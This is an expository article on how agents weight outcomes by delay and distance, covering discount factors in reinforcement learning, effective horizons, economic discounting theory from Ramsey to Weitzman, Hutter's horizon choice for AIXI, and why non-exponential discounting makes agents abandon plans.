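# How an agent trades near-term against long-term goals, and local against distant outcomes

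## Goal hierarchies, horizons and discount factors

Intertemporal choice is choice among outcomes that occur at different times, such as a smaller gain now and a larger one later, or a loss today and a benefit to someone else in fifty years. The agent making the choice weights each outcome according to its delay. Economists, psychologists, moral philosophers and computer scientists all study these weights, and many of them use a discount function, which gives the present weight of an outcome at each future delay. Distance in space raises a similar question, because a decision can do good in one place and harm in another. Spatial discounting means giving an outcome less weight because it occurs farther away.

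The choice gets harder when an agent has several goals and some of them exist only to serve others. A student revises tonight to pass an exam in June, and wants to pass the exam to get into a career. This is a goal hierarchy, in which short-term goals serve longer-term or wider ones. A student who gives the future too little weight never revises, while one who gives it too much may give up every present good for a career that keeps getting further away.

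### Agents, rewards and policies

The most exact vocabulary for these problems comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how a program can learn from rewards. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, distinguishes the agent, which learns and makes decisions, from the environment, which is everything outside the agent. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and selects an action. One step later, it receives a number, called the reward, and enters a new state. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, either an action or a probability for each possible action.

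For a forester who owns a stand of trees, the state is the stand's age and condition, the actions each year are to fell it or leave it, and the reward is that year's income from timber. "Fell the trees once they are sixty years old" is a policy. A step here lasts one year, but in other problems it may last a millisecond or have no fixed length, so a claim about how many steps ahead an agent looks means little unless the reader knows what a step is.

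The textbook assumes that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. A reward that meets this condition is called Markovian. The assumption restricts how the state is described more than it restricts what kind of world can be modeled. If last year's storm still affects the value of the timber, the state has to include the storm damage.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes* also adopts the reward hypothesis, which holds that having a goal means maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. The chapter acknowledges that the framework may not usefully represent every decision problem. To use the framework, a forester who wants income, a safe valley and nesting sites for woodpeckers must first value all three on a single scale.

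### Final goals and subgoals

A final goal is something the agent wants for its own sake. A subgoal is an objective that the agent pursues, usually over several actions, to serve a higher goal. A forester, for example, thins the stand and repairs the access road to get a good harvest. If the logs could leave by river, the forester would have no reason to repair the road.

An agent rewarded for reaching a subgoal may pursue it even when doing so hurts the larger goal. In the chess example of *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a program rewarded for taking pieces might find ways to take them even if it loses the game. The chapter recommends rewarding the program only for winning.

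When a win is many moves away, however, a learner has trouble working out which moves led to it. Hierarchical reinforcement learning addresses this by giving the agent subgoals without changing the final reward. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) survey the field in *Discovering Temporal Structure*. They build their account on the option, a course of behaviour defined by a condition for starting, a policy to follow and a condition for stopping. An option often has its own reward, which is internal to the agent and distinct from the environment's reward. In their example of a robot learning to grasp, the option's reward is positive when the robot holds the object, and a separate high-level policy learns when grasping is useful for the task. Some versions also give each goal its own discount setting, which determines the timescale for reaching it.

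### The discounted sum

Suppose a policy leads to the rewards r_0, r_1, r_2 and so on. To compare this stream with another, the agent needs to turn each into one number. The standard choice is the discounted sum:

Σ γ^t r_t = r_0 + γ r_1 + γ^2 r_2 + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight for each further step of delay. Using the same factor at every step is called exponential discounting. If the rewards are uncertain, the agent maximises the expected discounted sum. When γ = 0, only the first reward counts, so the agent is completely myopic. As γ approaches 1, later rewards count for nearly as much as early ones.

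If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the discounted sum stays finite even when the stream of rewards never ends. A reward of 1 at every step, for example, is worth 1/(1−γ). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that discounting also makes values easier to compute. Under a given policy, the value of a state equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. An algorithm can therefore start with a guess at all the values and apply this equation repeatedly. Each pass shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, so the guesses converge, quickly at γ = 0.5 and slowly at γ = 0.99. These mathematical benefits don't show that an agent has good reason to discount; risk, growing wealth and impatience are separate arguments for doing so.

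Other objectives don't use γ. In a task that always ends, such as a game of chess, the total reward is finite without discounting. For an endless task, the agent can maximize the long-run average reward.

Raising γ can change an agent's choice and then change it back. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of a fork whose right-hand branch pays 0, then 50, then −50. That branch is worth 50γ − 50γ^2, which is zero at γ = 0, peaks at 12.5 when γ = 0.5 and returns to zero at γ = 1. The agent goes right only for intermediate values of γ, because at low γ the gain of 50 has almost no weight, and at high γ the loss that follows nearly cancels it.

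### The effective horizon

The weights 1, γ, γ^2 and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), which is the usual measure of the effective horizon, or roughly how far ahead outcomes still matter. The horizon is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99, so a small change in γ can make it ten times longer. An agent with γ = 0.9 gives future rewards the same total weight as an agent that counts the next ten rewards in full and ignores all later ones.

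Exponential discounting reduces the weight of rewards gradually, with no sharp cut-off at the horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away still has a weight of 0.35, and the rewards from that point onward hold 35% of the total weight. Other definitions place the horizon elsewhere. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, uses "effective horizon" for the delay beyond which about half the weight remains, ln 2/ln(1/γ) steps, and calls 1/(1−γ) the "quasi-horizon". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon as the number of steps needed to include all but a chosen share ε of the weight, which under exponential discounting is log_γ ε, rounded up.

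| γ | 1/(1−γ) | Steps covering half the weight | Steps covering 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 44 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 14 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 459 |

The definitions give horizons that differ by a factor of more than six, so horizons from different papers may not be comparable. Hutter says an agent with γ = 0.95 looks about 10 to 20 steps ahead, a range that includes the first two measures.

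The length of an agent's horizon can determine whether it seeks information. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an agent that plans for reward alone with one whose objective also gives value to information. On a diagnosis task at γ = 0.9, both made about six observations and behaved identically. At γ = 0.99, the information-seeking agent succeeded more often, by 7 percentage points on the diagnosis task and by 22 on a bandit task, a choice among actions with unknown payoffs. The difference did not appear at γ = 0.95. On a third task, with only one kind of observation, both agents succeeded at least 99% of the time at every γ tested. The γ needed therefore depends on the length of the useful chain of steps.

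### The forester's choice over time

The forester can fell the stand now for 10 units or in 20 years for 30. To keep the arithmetic plain, assume no other income or costs, no risk of fire and no replanting. Seen from today, waiting is worth 30γ^20. The two choices balance when

30γ^20 = 10, so γ = (1/3)^(1/20) ≈ 0.947.

The forester waits if the annual γ is high enough and otherwise fells the trees now. The later harvest is worth only 3.6 units today at γ = 0.9, but 24.5 at γ = 0.99. Small differences matter near the threshold. A forester with γ = 0.94 values waiting at 8.7 units and fells, while a neighbour with γ = 0.95 values it at 10.8 and waits. The threshold can also be expressed as a growth rate. Timber that triples in value over 20 years gains about 5.6% a year, so waiting is better for anyone whose annual discount rate is below that.

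A large enough outcome can determine a choice even when it lies well beyond the effective horizon. If the later harvest were worth 100 units, a forester with γ = 0.9, whose effective horizon is ten years, would value it at 12.2 units now and wait the full twenty years for it.

Felling also causes flood damage downstream, in a valley where the forester does not live. The annual discount factor γ weights this damage only by when it happens, so the forester needs a second weight for where it happens. Waiting 20 years to fell the trees would only delay the flood.

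### Predicting, planning and caring

People often call an agent far-sighted without saying whether they mean how far ahead it can predict, plan or care. How far it can predict depends on its knowledge of the world. How far it plans is the number of steps it works through before acting. How far ahead it cares depends on the weights in its objective, which γ sets in the discounted sum.

How far ahead an agent cares, plans and predicts can differ widely. A forester may care about a grandchild's income, plan felling for the next ten years and have no idea what timber will sell for after five. A company may have a sound fifty-year forecast of flood risk and still base every decision on this year's profit.

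In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) use separate discount factors for the evaluation horizon and the planning horizon. The evaluation horizon is part of the problem and determines how to judge a policy. The planning horizon is a setting in the algorithm that the programmer can change. The two are easily confused because planning programs commonly convert γ into a search depth of 1/(1−γ), so the same symbol represents both. They also show that when an agent has learned its model of the world from limited data, planning over a shorter horizon can produce a better policy, even when that policy is judged over the longer evaluation horizon. They attribute this to overfitting, since a longer planning horizon allows more candidate policies and so makes the agent more likely to pick one that looks good only because of errors in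 the model.

A goal hierarchy can also shorten planning without changing what the agent cares about. According to Klissarov and colleagues, a sequence of hundreds of elementary steps may reduce to a few decisions about options.

Short-sighted behaviour is therefore weak evidence of a low γ. A forester who cuts the trees today may discount steeply, may doubt the forecast of 30 units, or may never have worked out what waiting would yield. Better forecasts would reduce the doubt without changing γ.

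### Levin's cognitive light cone

In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, the biologist Michael Levin (2019) pictures the extent of an agent's goals in time and space as a "cognitive light cone", named after the diagrams that physicists use in relativity theory. Time runs up the vertical axis, the three dimensions of space share the horizontal one, and the agent sits at the centre. The boundary encloses the most distant events that the agent can measure and tries to regulate. A tick's region is tiny. A dog has a good memory but little ability to plan, and Levin thinks it impossible to make a dog care about what will happen several miles away or in two weeks. Humans anticipate decades ahead and sometimes act on a planetary scale. The forester's decision would occupy a region 20 years tall and wide enough to include the valley.

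The boundary can also shrink. Healthy cells work together to maintain organs for decades. In Levin's account, a cell that turns cancerous loses contact with its neighbours and reverts to its own growth, which may kill the host within a year.

The 2019 definition combines measuring, modelling and acting, which leaves it unclear whether the cone shows foresight or concern. Levin's later paper, *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)* (2022), specifies that distances on the diagram stand for the size of the goals a system can represent and work toward, not how far it can sense. In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) give the cone more dimensions, including memory, anticipation, control and a "radius of care", and note that these need not grow together. Their example is the honey bee, which may navigate over a relatively large range while having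 little temporal depth. On this version, a single outline on two axes only roughly summarises any agent.

The cone is still a proposal about biological agents, not an established measure. Levin meant it to cover artificial agents too, but he called it semi-quantitative and wrote that it needed much more work before researchers in animal behaviour or AI could readily apply it. The outlines for the tick and the dog are sketches. The cone also lacks a discount function, which is needed to trade one goal against another when both lie inside the boundary, as the forester's early and late harvests do.

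## Discount functions and the reasons for discounting

Exponential discounting is only one way to weight outcomes by their delay. The forester might count the next twenty years in full and ignore everything later, or might discount steeply at first and hardly at all later. Each rule is a different discount function and gives the later harvest a different weight. Whether the forester has good reason to use any of them depends partly on facts, such as the risk of fire, and partly on the forester's values.

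### The main weighting rules

Exponential discounting gives an outcome t steps away a weight of γ^t. Hyperbolic discounting gives it a weight of 1/(1+kt), which falls faster at first when k is larger. An agent with a moving window counts every reward in full up to a fixed number of steps ahead and ignores later ones. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, call this a constant horizon and note that game-playing programs with a fixed search depth commonly use it.

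These three rules depend only on the delay, but two others also depend on the agent's age. Under a fixed lifetime, the agent counts every reward in full until a set date and nothing afterwards, so it has fewer steps left to count as it ages. Power discounting gives the reward at step n of the agent's life a weight of 1/n^β, with β above 1. For an agent of age a, a reward t steps ahead then has a weight of (a/(a+t))^β relative to a reward now, so an older agent discounts the same delay less.

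| Rule | 1 step away | 10 steps away | 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Moving window of 20 steps | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed lifetime ending at step 50, agent aged 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed lifetime ending at step 50, agent aged 45 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Power, β = 2, agent aged 1 | 0.25 | 0.008 | 0.0001 |
| Power, β = 2, agent aged 100 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.25 |

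The exponential and hyperbolic curves start almost together and then separate. The exponential weight falls by 10% at every step. The hyperbolic weight falls by 9% over the first step but by only 0.9% between steps 100 and 101, and by then it is more than 3,000 times the exponential weight. The moving window and the fixed lifetime both give constant weight up to a cutoff and zero weight after it. The window's cutoff moves forward as the agent ages, while the fixed lifetime's cutoff stays at the same date, so the agent gets closer to it.

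Jamison and Jamison (2010) point out that an agent that discounts exponentially, at a constant rate, can give the far future noticeable weight only by hardly discounting at all in the short and medium term. With γ = 0.99, for example, an outcome 100 steps away keeps 37% of its weight, and one ten steps away keeps 90%. Economists who appraise long-lived environmental and health projects have therefore increasingly proposed rates that change with time.

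### Samuelson's formula and Koopmans's axioms

The economist Paul Samuelson gave exponential discounting its modern form in 1937, while working on a different problem. As Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, explains, he wanted to measure utility, the satisfaction a person gets from income, on a scale that shows how large a change in satisfaction is. What people buy at a given moment reveals only which goods they prefer. Samuelson therefore imagined a person who spreads income over time, with constant prices and tastes, to maximise the total of

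U(x) e^(−πt),

where U(x) is the utility of income x and π is a constant discount rate. The factor e^(−π) does the work of γ. Given π and the interest rate, the person's spending pattern would show how quickly the utility of extra income falls as income rises. The exponential form was an assumption of this method. Samuelson himself noted that his equations hold only for someone who allocates all the spending at the start of the period.

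Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save, and in part of the paper he discounted future utility at a constant rate. In his illustration, utility now counts for twice as much as utility a century later, which implies a rate of about 0.7% a year. He argued that the rate had to be constant if successive generations were to share one system of preferences. If the rate were higher for the first fifty years than afterwards, people in 1928 would compare enjoyments in 2000 and 2050 at the lower rate, but people alive in 2000 would compare them at the higher one.

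Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, approached the question from the other direction. He did not assume a discount rate. He began with simple conditions on how an agent values endless programmes of consumption, and showed that they logically imply impatience for at least some broad classes of programme. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, restate his two intuitive axioms. According to one, trade-offs between the first two periods do not depend on what happens later. The other is stationarity:

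(α, x_1, x_2, …) is at least as good as (α, y_1, y_2, …) exactly when (x_1, x_2, …) is at least as good as (y_1, y_2, …).

If two programmes start with the same consumption α, the agent ranks them the same way after deleting that period and moving everything else one period earlier. A forester comparing two felling plans that both bring in 5 units this year can ignore this year and compare the rest of each plan as if it began now.

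By repeating this step, the agent can remove a shared delay of any length. An agent that prefers 10 units now to 15 units in ten steps must therefore prefer 10 units in 100 steps to 15 units in 110. An exponential discounter always meets this condition, because the extra delay multiplies both values by γ^100. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.1 violates it, because it values the first pair at 10 and 7.5 and takes the earlier reward, but values the second pair at 0.91 and 1.25 and takes the later one. The agent makes both comparisons on the same day, so stationarity alone does not determine whether it will later keep to its plan.

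Bleichrodt and colleagues prove that an agent satisfies these axioms, along with some technical conditions, exactly when it maximises an exponentially discounted sum with a single discount factor between 0 and 1. The two axioms keep the ratio between successive weights constant but do not force it below 1, as impatience requires. A ratio of 1 or more would give many endless programmes an infinite value. Bleichrodt and colleagues rule this out with a condition called tail robustness, under which a sufficiently remote future has little effect on a preference. They also fix a flaw in Koopmans's work, which required the agent to rank every conceivable programme and so unintentionally forced utility to be bounded.

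The theorem does not determine γ, since 0.999999 satisfies the axioms as well as 0.5. The case for stationarity may also depend on whose consumption the agent is ranking. Asheim et al. (2020) consider stationarity for streams in which each entry is the wellbeing of a generation. In that setting, the axiom restricts how a society may trade one generation's interests against another's, so it needs an ethical defence as well as a mathematical one.

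### The risk that the outcome never comes

Some reasons for discounting disappear when the facts change. A forester who discounts a later harvest because fire might destroy it should stop if the stand becomes fireproof. A forester who simply wants income sooner will still discount it. This is pure time preference, which gives an outcome less weight only because it comes later.

Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, describe risk as the conventional reason to discount, citing Menahem Yaari's 1965 work. In their example, a blackbird waits by a bush for raspberries to ripen, but a flock of crows may eat them first. The hazard rate λ is the chance per unit of time that the crows arrive, given that they have not yet come. If λ is constant, the berries survive to time t with probability e^(−λt), and the blackbird should multiply their value by that probability.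 At a hazard rate of 0.1 a day, berries that ripen in ten days are worth 37% of berries available now. The survival probabilities therefore form a discount function. Under standard economic theory, as Said (2018) explains in *Hyperbolic discounting*, a reward with a 60% chance of arriving is worth 60% of the same reward now.

Risk and pure time preference can produce identical choices. If an agent discounts at a rate δ from impatience and also faces a hazard λ, its total weight is

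e^(−δt) × e^(−λt) = e^(−(δ+λ)t).

An observer who sees only the agent's choices can estimate δ + λ but not each part. To separate them, the observer needs to know how secure the agent thinks the outcome is. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) separate the two for payoffs that may lack credibility. They treat the discount for doubtful credibility as additional to pure time preference, which would remain even if everyone agreed the payoff was guaranteed.

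Lattimore and Hutter note that one can justify exponential discounting by supposing that the agent dies with probability 1−γ at each step and does not care about anything afterwards. This justification depends on the agent's values as well as its chance of dying. A forester who wants the timber for personal use has reason to discount for death. A forester who wants a grandchild to have it should discount for fire, storms and the grandchild's death, but not for the forester's own death, which leaves the timber's value unchanged.

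An agent can account for risk either in its forecast or in its discount factor, but doing both counts the same risk twice. Suppose fire has a 1% chance of destroying the stand each year. The expected later harvest is then 30 × 0.99^20, or 24.5 units. If the forester also lowers γ from 1 to 0.99 because of fire, the value falls again, to 20.1. Lattimore and Hutter discuss leaving all discounting to the model of the environment, which can represent risk and even preferences about timing in more detail than a list of weights can. They find this approach elegant, but add that an explicit discount function lets the person controlling the agent directly adjust its short-sightedness.

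Waiting can also have drawbacks. Dasgupta and Maskin mention that the blackbird waiting by the bush may use up energy or miss food elsewhere. These are also facts that a sufficiently detailed forecast would include.

### Sozou's unknown hazard rate

The blackbird is unlikely to know the exact hazard rate. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed that uncertainty about a constant hazard can produce hyperbolic discounting. Suppose the agent's beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low hazards are more likely than high ones:

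f(λ) = (1/k) e^(−λ/k).

For any given λ, the reward survives to time t with probability e^(−λt). The agent averages this probability over every possible value of λ:

∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) ∫₀^∞ e^(−λ(t + 1/k)) dλ = (1/k) × 1/(t + 1/k) = 1/(1+kt).

The result is exactly the hyperbola. With a known hazard of 0.1 a day, a reward 100 days away has a weight of about 0.00005. If the hazard is unknown but has a mean of 0.1, the weight is 0.09, because the average includes some very safe environments in which the reward would probably last.

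The discount rate falls with delay even though the true hazard never changes. A reward that has survived for a long time was probably in little danger all along, so survival to time t lowers the agent's estimate of the hazard to k/(1+kt). With k = 0.1 per day, this estimate is 0.05 after ten days and about 0.009 after 100.

Sozou therefore explains hyperbolic discounting by facts and beliefs about risk. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* points out that his assumptions leave no role for dislike of waiting. His derivation shows that a hyperbolic discounter may be responding sensibly to an unknown risk, but not that actual hyperbolic discounters are doing so. According to Dasgupta and Maskin, an agent in Sozou's model becomes more patient as the wait passes without a loss, so the model cannot explain people who switch to a smaller reward as it draws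 near.

### Growing wealth and the Ramsey rule

An extra unit of income usually benefits a rich person less than a poor one. If people will be richer in the future, this is a reason to give later income less weight, even if it is certain to arrive and the agent is not impatient. Ramsey therefore distinguished the discount rate for utility from the rate for money. Someone who can borrow and lend at 5% treats £100 now and £105 next year as equivalent, regardless of whether they would rather enjoy things sooner or later.

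His equation for the best path of saving links the interest rate, r, to the discount rate on utility, δ. On the best path, marginal utility, u, which is the benefit from one more unit of consumption, falls at the proportional rate r − δ. If it fell more slowly, postponing some consumption would do more good, because the interest earned would outweigh the lower discounted benefit per unit.

The familiar form follows after one more assumption. Let marginal utility be x^(−η), where x is consumption and η measures how quickly the benefit of an extra unit declines. If consumption grows at rate g, marginal utility falls at rate ηg. Setting ηg equal to r − δ gives the Ramsey rule:

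r = δ + ηg.

With δ = 1%, η = 2 and g = 2%, the rate is 5%. The growth rate, g, is a factual matter. η is partly factual too, since it reflects how much less an extra unit of consumption benefits someone who is already richer, but choosing it for several generations also means deciding how much priority the poorer ones should have. δ is a value judgment when it stands for pure time preference, although some economists also include the risk of extinction or disaster in it.

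Suppose the forester has other income that grows by 2% a year and is so large that the harvest adds little to it. After 20 years, this income is 49% higher. With η = 1, an extra unit at that point brings 67% of the benefit it would bring today, so the harvest of 30 units is worth about 20 of today's units. If the income instead shrinks by 2% a year, a unit in 20 years is worth about 50% more than one today, and the discount rate is negative.

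Two people may use the same discount rate for different reasons. One chooses 3% because of pure time preference and expects no growth. The other has no pure time preference and reaches 3% from η = 1.5 and growth of 2%. If they learn that growth will be zero, the first still gives a benefit in 100 years a weight of 0.05, while the second gives it a weight of 1.

The wealth argument works best for money and things money can buy. It is a weaker reason to discount a drowning in the valley, since richer people do not obviously lose less when they die.

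### Averaging over uncertain rates

Nobody knows how fast an economy will grow over the next century, so the correct r for a distant benefit is uncertain. Dasgupta and Maskin note that Martin Weitzman obtained the same result as Sozou in 2001, and used it to argue that the discount rate for public projects should decline as the horizon gets longer. The agent averages the weights produced by each possible rate, not the rates themselves. If 1% and 7% are equally likely, the effective rate over t years is

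r(t) = −(1/t) ln[½ e^(−0.01t) + ½ e^(−0.07t)].

| Delay | Weight at 1% | Weight at 7% | Average weight | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.990 | 0.932 | 0.961 | 4.0% |
| 10 years | 0.905 | 0.497 | 0.701 | 3.6% |
| 100 years | 0.368 | 0.001 | 0.184 | 1.7% |

After 100 years, nearly all of the average comes from the 1% case rather than the 7% case. This matters for large projects. A flood that would cost a million units in a century has a present cost of about 184,000 under this average but about 18,000 at a constant 4%.

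Calculating forwards seems to give the opposite answer. One unit invested for 100 years grows to 2.7 at 1% and to 1,097 at 7%. The average is about 550, which corresponds to a constant rate of 6.3%. Economists call this disagreement the Weitzman–Gollier puzzle. Christian Gollier and Weitzman later showed that the two methods agree if people plan their consumption optimally and the probabilities are adjusted for risk. They recommended a rate that declines towards its lowest possible value.

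Weitzman's averaging makes the most sense when the uncertainty is about facts. If one adviser sets δ at 1% and another at 7% because they disagree about how much to care about the future, averaging their weights is a compromise, and later evidence about growth will not show which of them was right.

### The dispute over pure time preference

Ramsey set δ at zero in the main part of his paper. He called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weakness of the imagination. The argument for his position is that happening later does not make an experience less good or bad. At δ = 3% a year, one person's suffering today outweighs the same suffering for each of 19 people a century from now, even if all of it is certain to occur and wealth does not affect the comparison.

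Against this, refusing to discount can demand a great deal from people alive now. Ramsey's savings rule requires that

rate of saving × marginal utility of consumption = highest attainable utility − current utility.

In Ramsey's illustration, a family with an income of £500 a year should save about £300. Spending the other £200 gives it a utility of 3, which is 5 short of the highest attainable utility of 8. An extra pound of spending would add about 1/60, and 300 × 1/60 equals the shortfall of 5. Ramsey admitted that this was far more saving than anyone would normally suggest. A defender of pure time preference can take such results as evidence that people now alive may give their own interests some priority.

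The £300 also depends on assumptions unrelated to δ. Ramsey chose the utility figures only as an illustration and left out wars and earthquakes, which he considered the most serious omission. He thought population growth would justify saving even more, while inventions that make income easier to earn would justify saving less. Someone who finds £300 excessive can therefore dispute the utility figures or the forecast before giving up equal treatment of the future.

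Another defence of discounting appeals to personal relationships. Parents may owe more to their children than to strangers born centuries later. But this justifies weighting people by their connection to the agent, and time matters only because that connection usually weakens over time. A descendant the agent will never meet and a stranger alive today might then deserve similar weight, but a discount rate based only on time would give the descendant less.

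The case for discounting also depends on whether the agent is trading outcomes within one life or between lives. A forester who fells early, preferring income at forty to income at sixty, bears the consequences personally. If felling would cause a flood in fifty years, it would harm people who had no part in the choice. Ramsey's objection is much stronger in the second case, because the discount reduces the weight given to other people's interests.

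Most people feel impatient, but that does not settle whether they should discount later rewards. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution gave animals and humans urges that lead to good choices in the situations they typically face. On this account, an urge to take food now may be an inherited response to the danger of losing it. This would explain why someone feels impatient about a guaranteed reward, but it would not give them a reason to discount it.

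### Finite sums and Hutter's choice of horizon

A different kind of reason for discounting is to keep the total finite. An endless stream that pays 1 at every step and another that pays 2 both have infinite totals, so an agent that compares totals cannot tell which is better. Exponential and power discounting make both totals finite, but hyperbolic discounting does not, because its weights, 1/(1+kt), shrink too slowly. Lattimore and Hutter suggest 1/(1+kt)^β, with β slightly above 1, as a replacement with similar properties. Sozou's averaging gives the same formula if the agent's beliefs about the hazard follow a gamma distribution, a family that includes the exponential distribution.

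This reason concerns how to compare streams, not the outcomes themselves. Any discount factor γ below 1 is enough to compare them, so this reason cannot justify choosing a discount rate of 3% over one of 0.001%.

Choosing a rate or a horizon is especially difficult for an agent that must work in any environment, since no particular task suggests how far ahead it should look. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) discusses this problem for AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that learns to maximise reward in an unknown environment. He considers the horizon the model's only significant arbitrary choice.

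A fixed lifetime is correct if the designer knows how long the agent will run. Usually the designer does not know, because how long people run an agent may depend on its performance. Exponential discounting is appropriate if the agent survives each step with probability γ. Without such a survival rate, the designer has to choose γ, which sets an arbitrary time scale of 1/(1−γ) steps. Hutter writes that "Every damping introduces a time scale." In *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, he adds that for every effective horizon some task requires a longer one. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

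Power discounting doesn't need a time scale fixed in advance, because the agent's horizon grows with its age. If the weight of step n is 1/(n(n+1)), for example, an agent of age a always has half its remaining weight within the next a steps. Hutter finds this appealing and compares it to people, who he thinks seldom plan further ahead than the number of years they have already lived. He suspects it would be good enough in practice, but is uncomfortable with limiting a general agent's foresight from the start. The designer still has to justify the choice of exponent.

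He prefers an alternative he calls the universal discount, which gives step n a weight of 2^(−K(n)), where K(n) is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs n. A remote step can keep a fairly high weight if its number has a short description, as 2^1000 does, so the agent's effective horizon grows faster than any computable function. A designer who wants a more short-sighted agent can shrink the later rewards instead of changing the discount. The drawback is that no program can calculate K exactly for every n.

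Hutter also considers removing the limit on the horizon, but in some environments an agent with an infinite horizon would postpone its reward forever. He leaves open whether the choice of horizon is a central problem for planning in any AI system or hardly matters as long as the horizon is very long and simple to specify, such as 2^(2^16) steps.

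## Why many discount functions make an agent abandon its plans

The choice of discount function also affects whether an agent carries out its plans. An agent is time-consistent if it still prefers its earlier plan when the time comes to carry it out, provided it has learned nothing new. Exponential discounters are time-consistent, but agents that use other discount functions often aren't, and in the worst cases they postpone a reward forever.

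### A preference that reverses

Suppose an agent gives a payment t days away a weight of 1/(1+0.2t), which is hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.2. It can have 100 in 30 days or 110 in 31 days. Today, these are worth

100/(1 + 0.2 × 30) = 14.3 and 110/(1 + 0.2 × 31) = 15.3,

so the agent plans to wait for the 110. Thirty days later, the 100 is available at once and has its full value, while the 110 is a day away and worth 110/1.2, or 91.7. The agent takes the 100, although the payments are the same and it has learned nothing new. Its preference changes five days before the smaller payment is due, when both options are worth 50.

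An exponential discounter never reverses in this way. On both days, it prefers the 110 if γ is above 0.91 and otherwise the 100.

An agent whose preferences violate Koopmans's stationarity axiom can abandon its plans. If it applies the same weights to the same delays every day, its choice between two distant payments can change as they get closer.

### Which discount functions are time-consistent

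In 1955, the economist Robert Strotz showed that exponential discounting is the only time-consistent rule among those that depend on delay alone. Lattimore and Hutter extend his result to agents whose discount function changes with age. Let d^k_t be the weight that an agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. The agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when, for each step k, there is a positive constant α_k such that

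d^k_t = α_k d^1_t for every t ≥ k.

In other words, the agent's later weights must be a rescaling of its first ones.

Rescaling is enough because multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies the value of every plan by that number, so the plans stay in the same order. It is also necessary. Suppose the agent must choose between a reward at step t_1 and another at a later step t_2, and at step 1 it values them equally. If the ratio between the two weights is different at step k, the agent will prefer one of the rewards at that step. If the other reward were slightly larger, the agent would choose it at step 1 but still abandon it at step k. A time-consistent agent must therefore keep the ratio between any two weights the same at every step.

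Strotz's result follows in a few lines. Let w(s) be the weight of a reward s steps away, whatever the agent's age. At step 1, a reward due at step t is t−1 steps away, so its weight is w(t−1). At step 2, its weight is w(t−2). The theorem requires a constant α such that

w(t−2) = α w(t−1) for every t ≥ 2.

Substituting s for t−2 gives w(s+1) = w(s)/α. Each step of delay multiplies the weight by γ = 1/α, so w(s) = w(0)γ^s, which is exponential discounting. Time consistency alone does not imply γ < 1.

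An agent can stay consistent even if its horizon changes with age. Under power discounting or a fixed lifetime, a reward's weight depends on its date and the agent never revises it, so the original plan already allows for the changing horizon.

The theorem also shows when a hyperbolic discounter will keep to its plan. Suppose both payments in the example face the same unknown hazard, as in Sozou's model, with k = 0.2. After 30 safe days, the agent's estimate of the hazard has fallen to 0.2/7, or about 0.029 a day, so 110 tomorrow is worth 106.9 and the agent still waits. The agent has rescaled its old weights, dividing them all by the chance of surviving 30 days. The reversal happens only if the agent resets its estimate to 0.2 every morning.

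Lattimore and Hutter prove that if an agent's discount weights change only slightly from one step to the next, its regret stays small. Regret here is how much worse the agent's actual behaviour is than its original plan, judged by the discount weights it started with. So rounding errors in an exponential discount function hardly matter, and neither does ignoring rewards beyond a sufficiently distant cutoff. Many small changes can still add up, and Lattimore and Hutter construct an environment in which regret comes close to their upper bound.

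### Always planning to stop at the next step

A moving window can produce much larger losses. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the agent's window covers only its current reward and the next one. At each step, it can stop and collect a reward or continue and receive nothing. The reward for stopping at step n is n/(n+1), so it rises from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4 and so on. After stopping, the agent receives nothing more.

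At step 1, the agent can stop for 1/2 or wait one step for 2/3, so it continues and plans to stop at step 2. At step 2, its window includes the 3/4 available at step 3, so it continues again. This repeats at every step, so the agent never earns anything.

An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 assigns values of 0.5, 0.6, 0.608 and 0.583 to stopping at steps 1, 2, 3 and 4. It plans to stop at step 3, still prefers to stop when it gets there, and collects a reward of 3/4. Lattimore and Hutter point out that game-playing programs with a fixed search depth seldom behave like the moving-window agent, presumably because few strategic games have rewards arranged this way.

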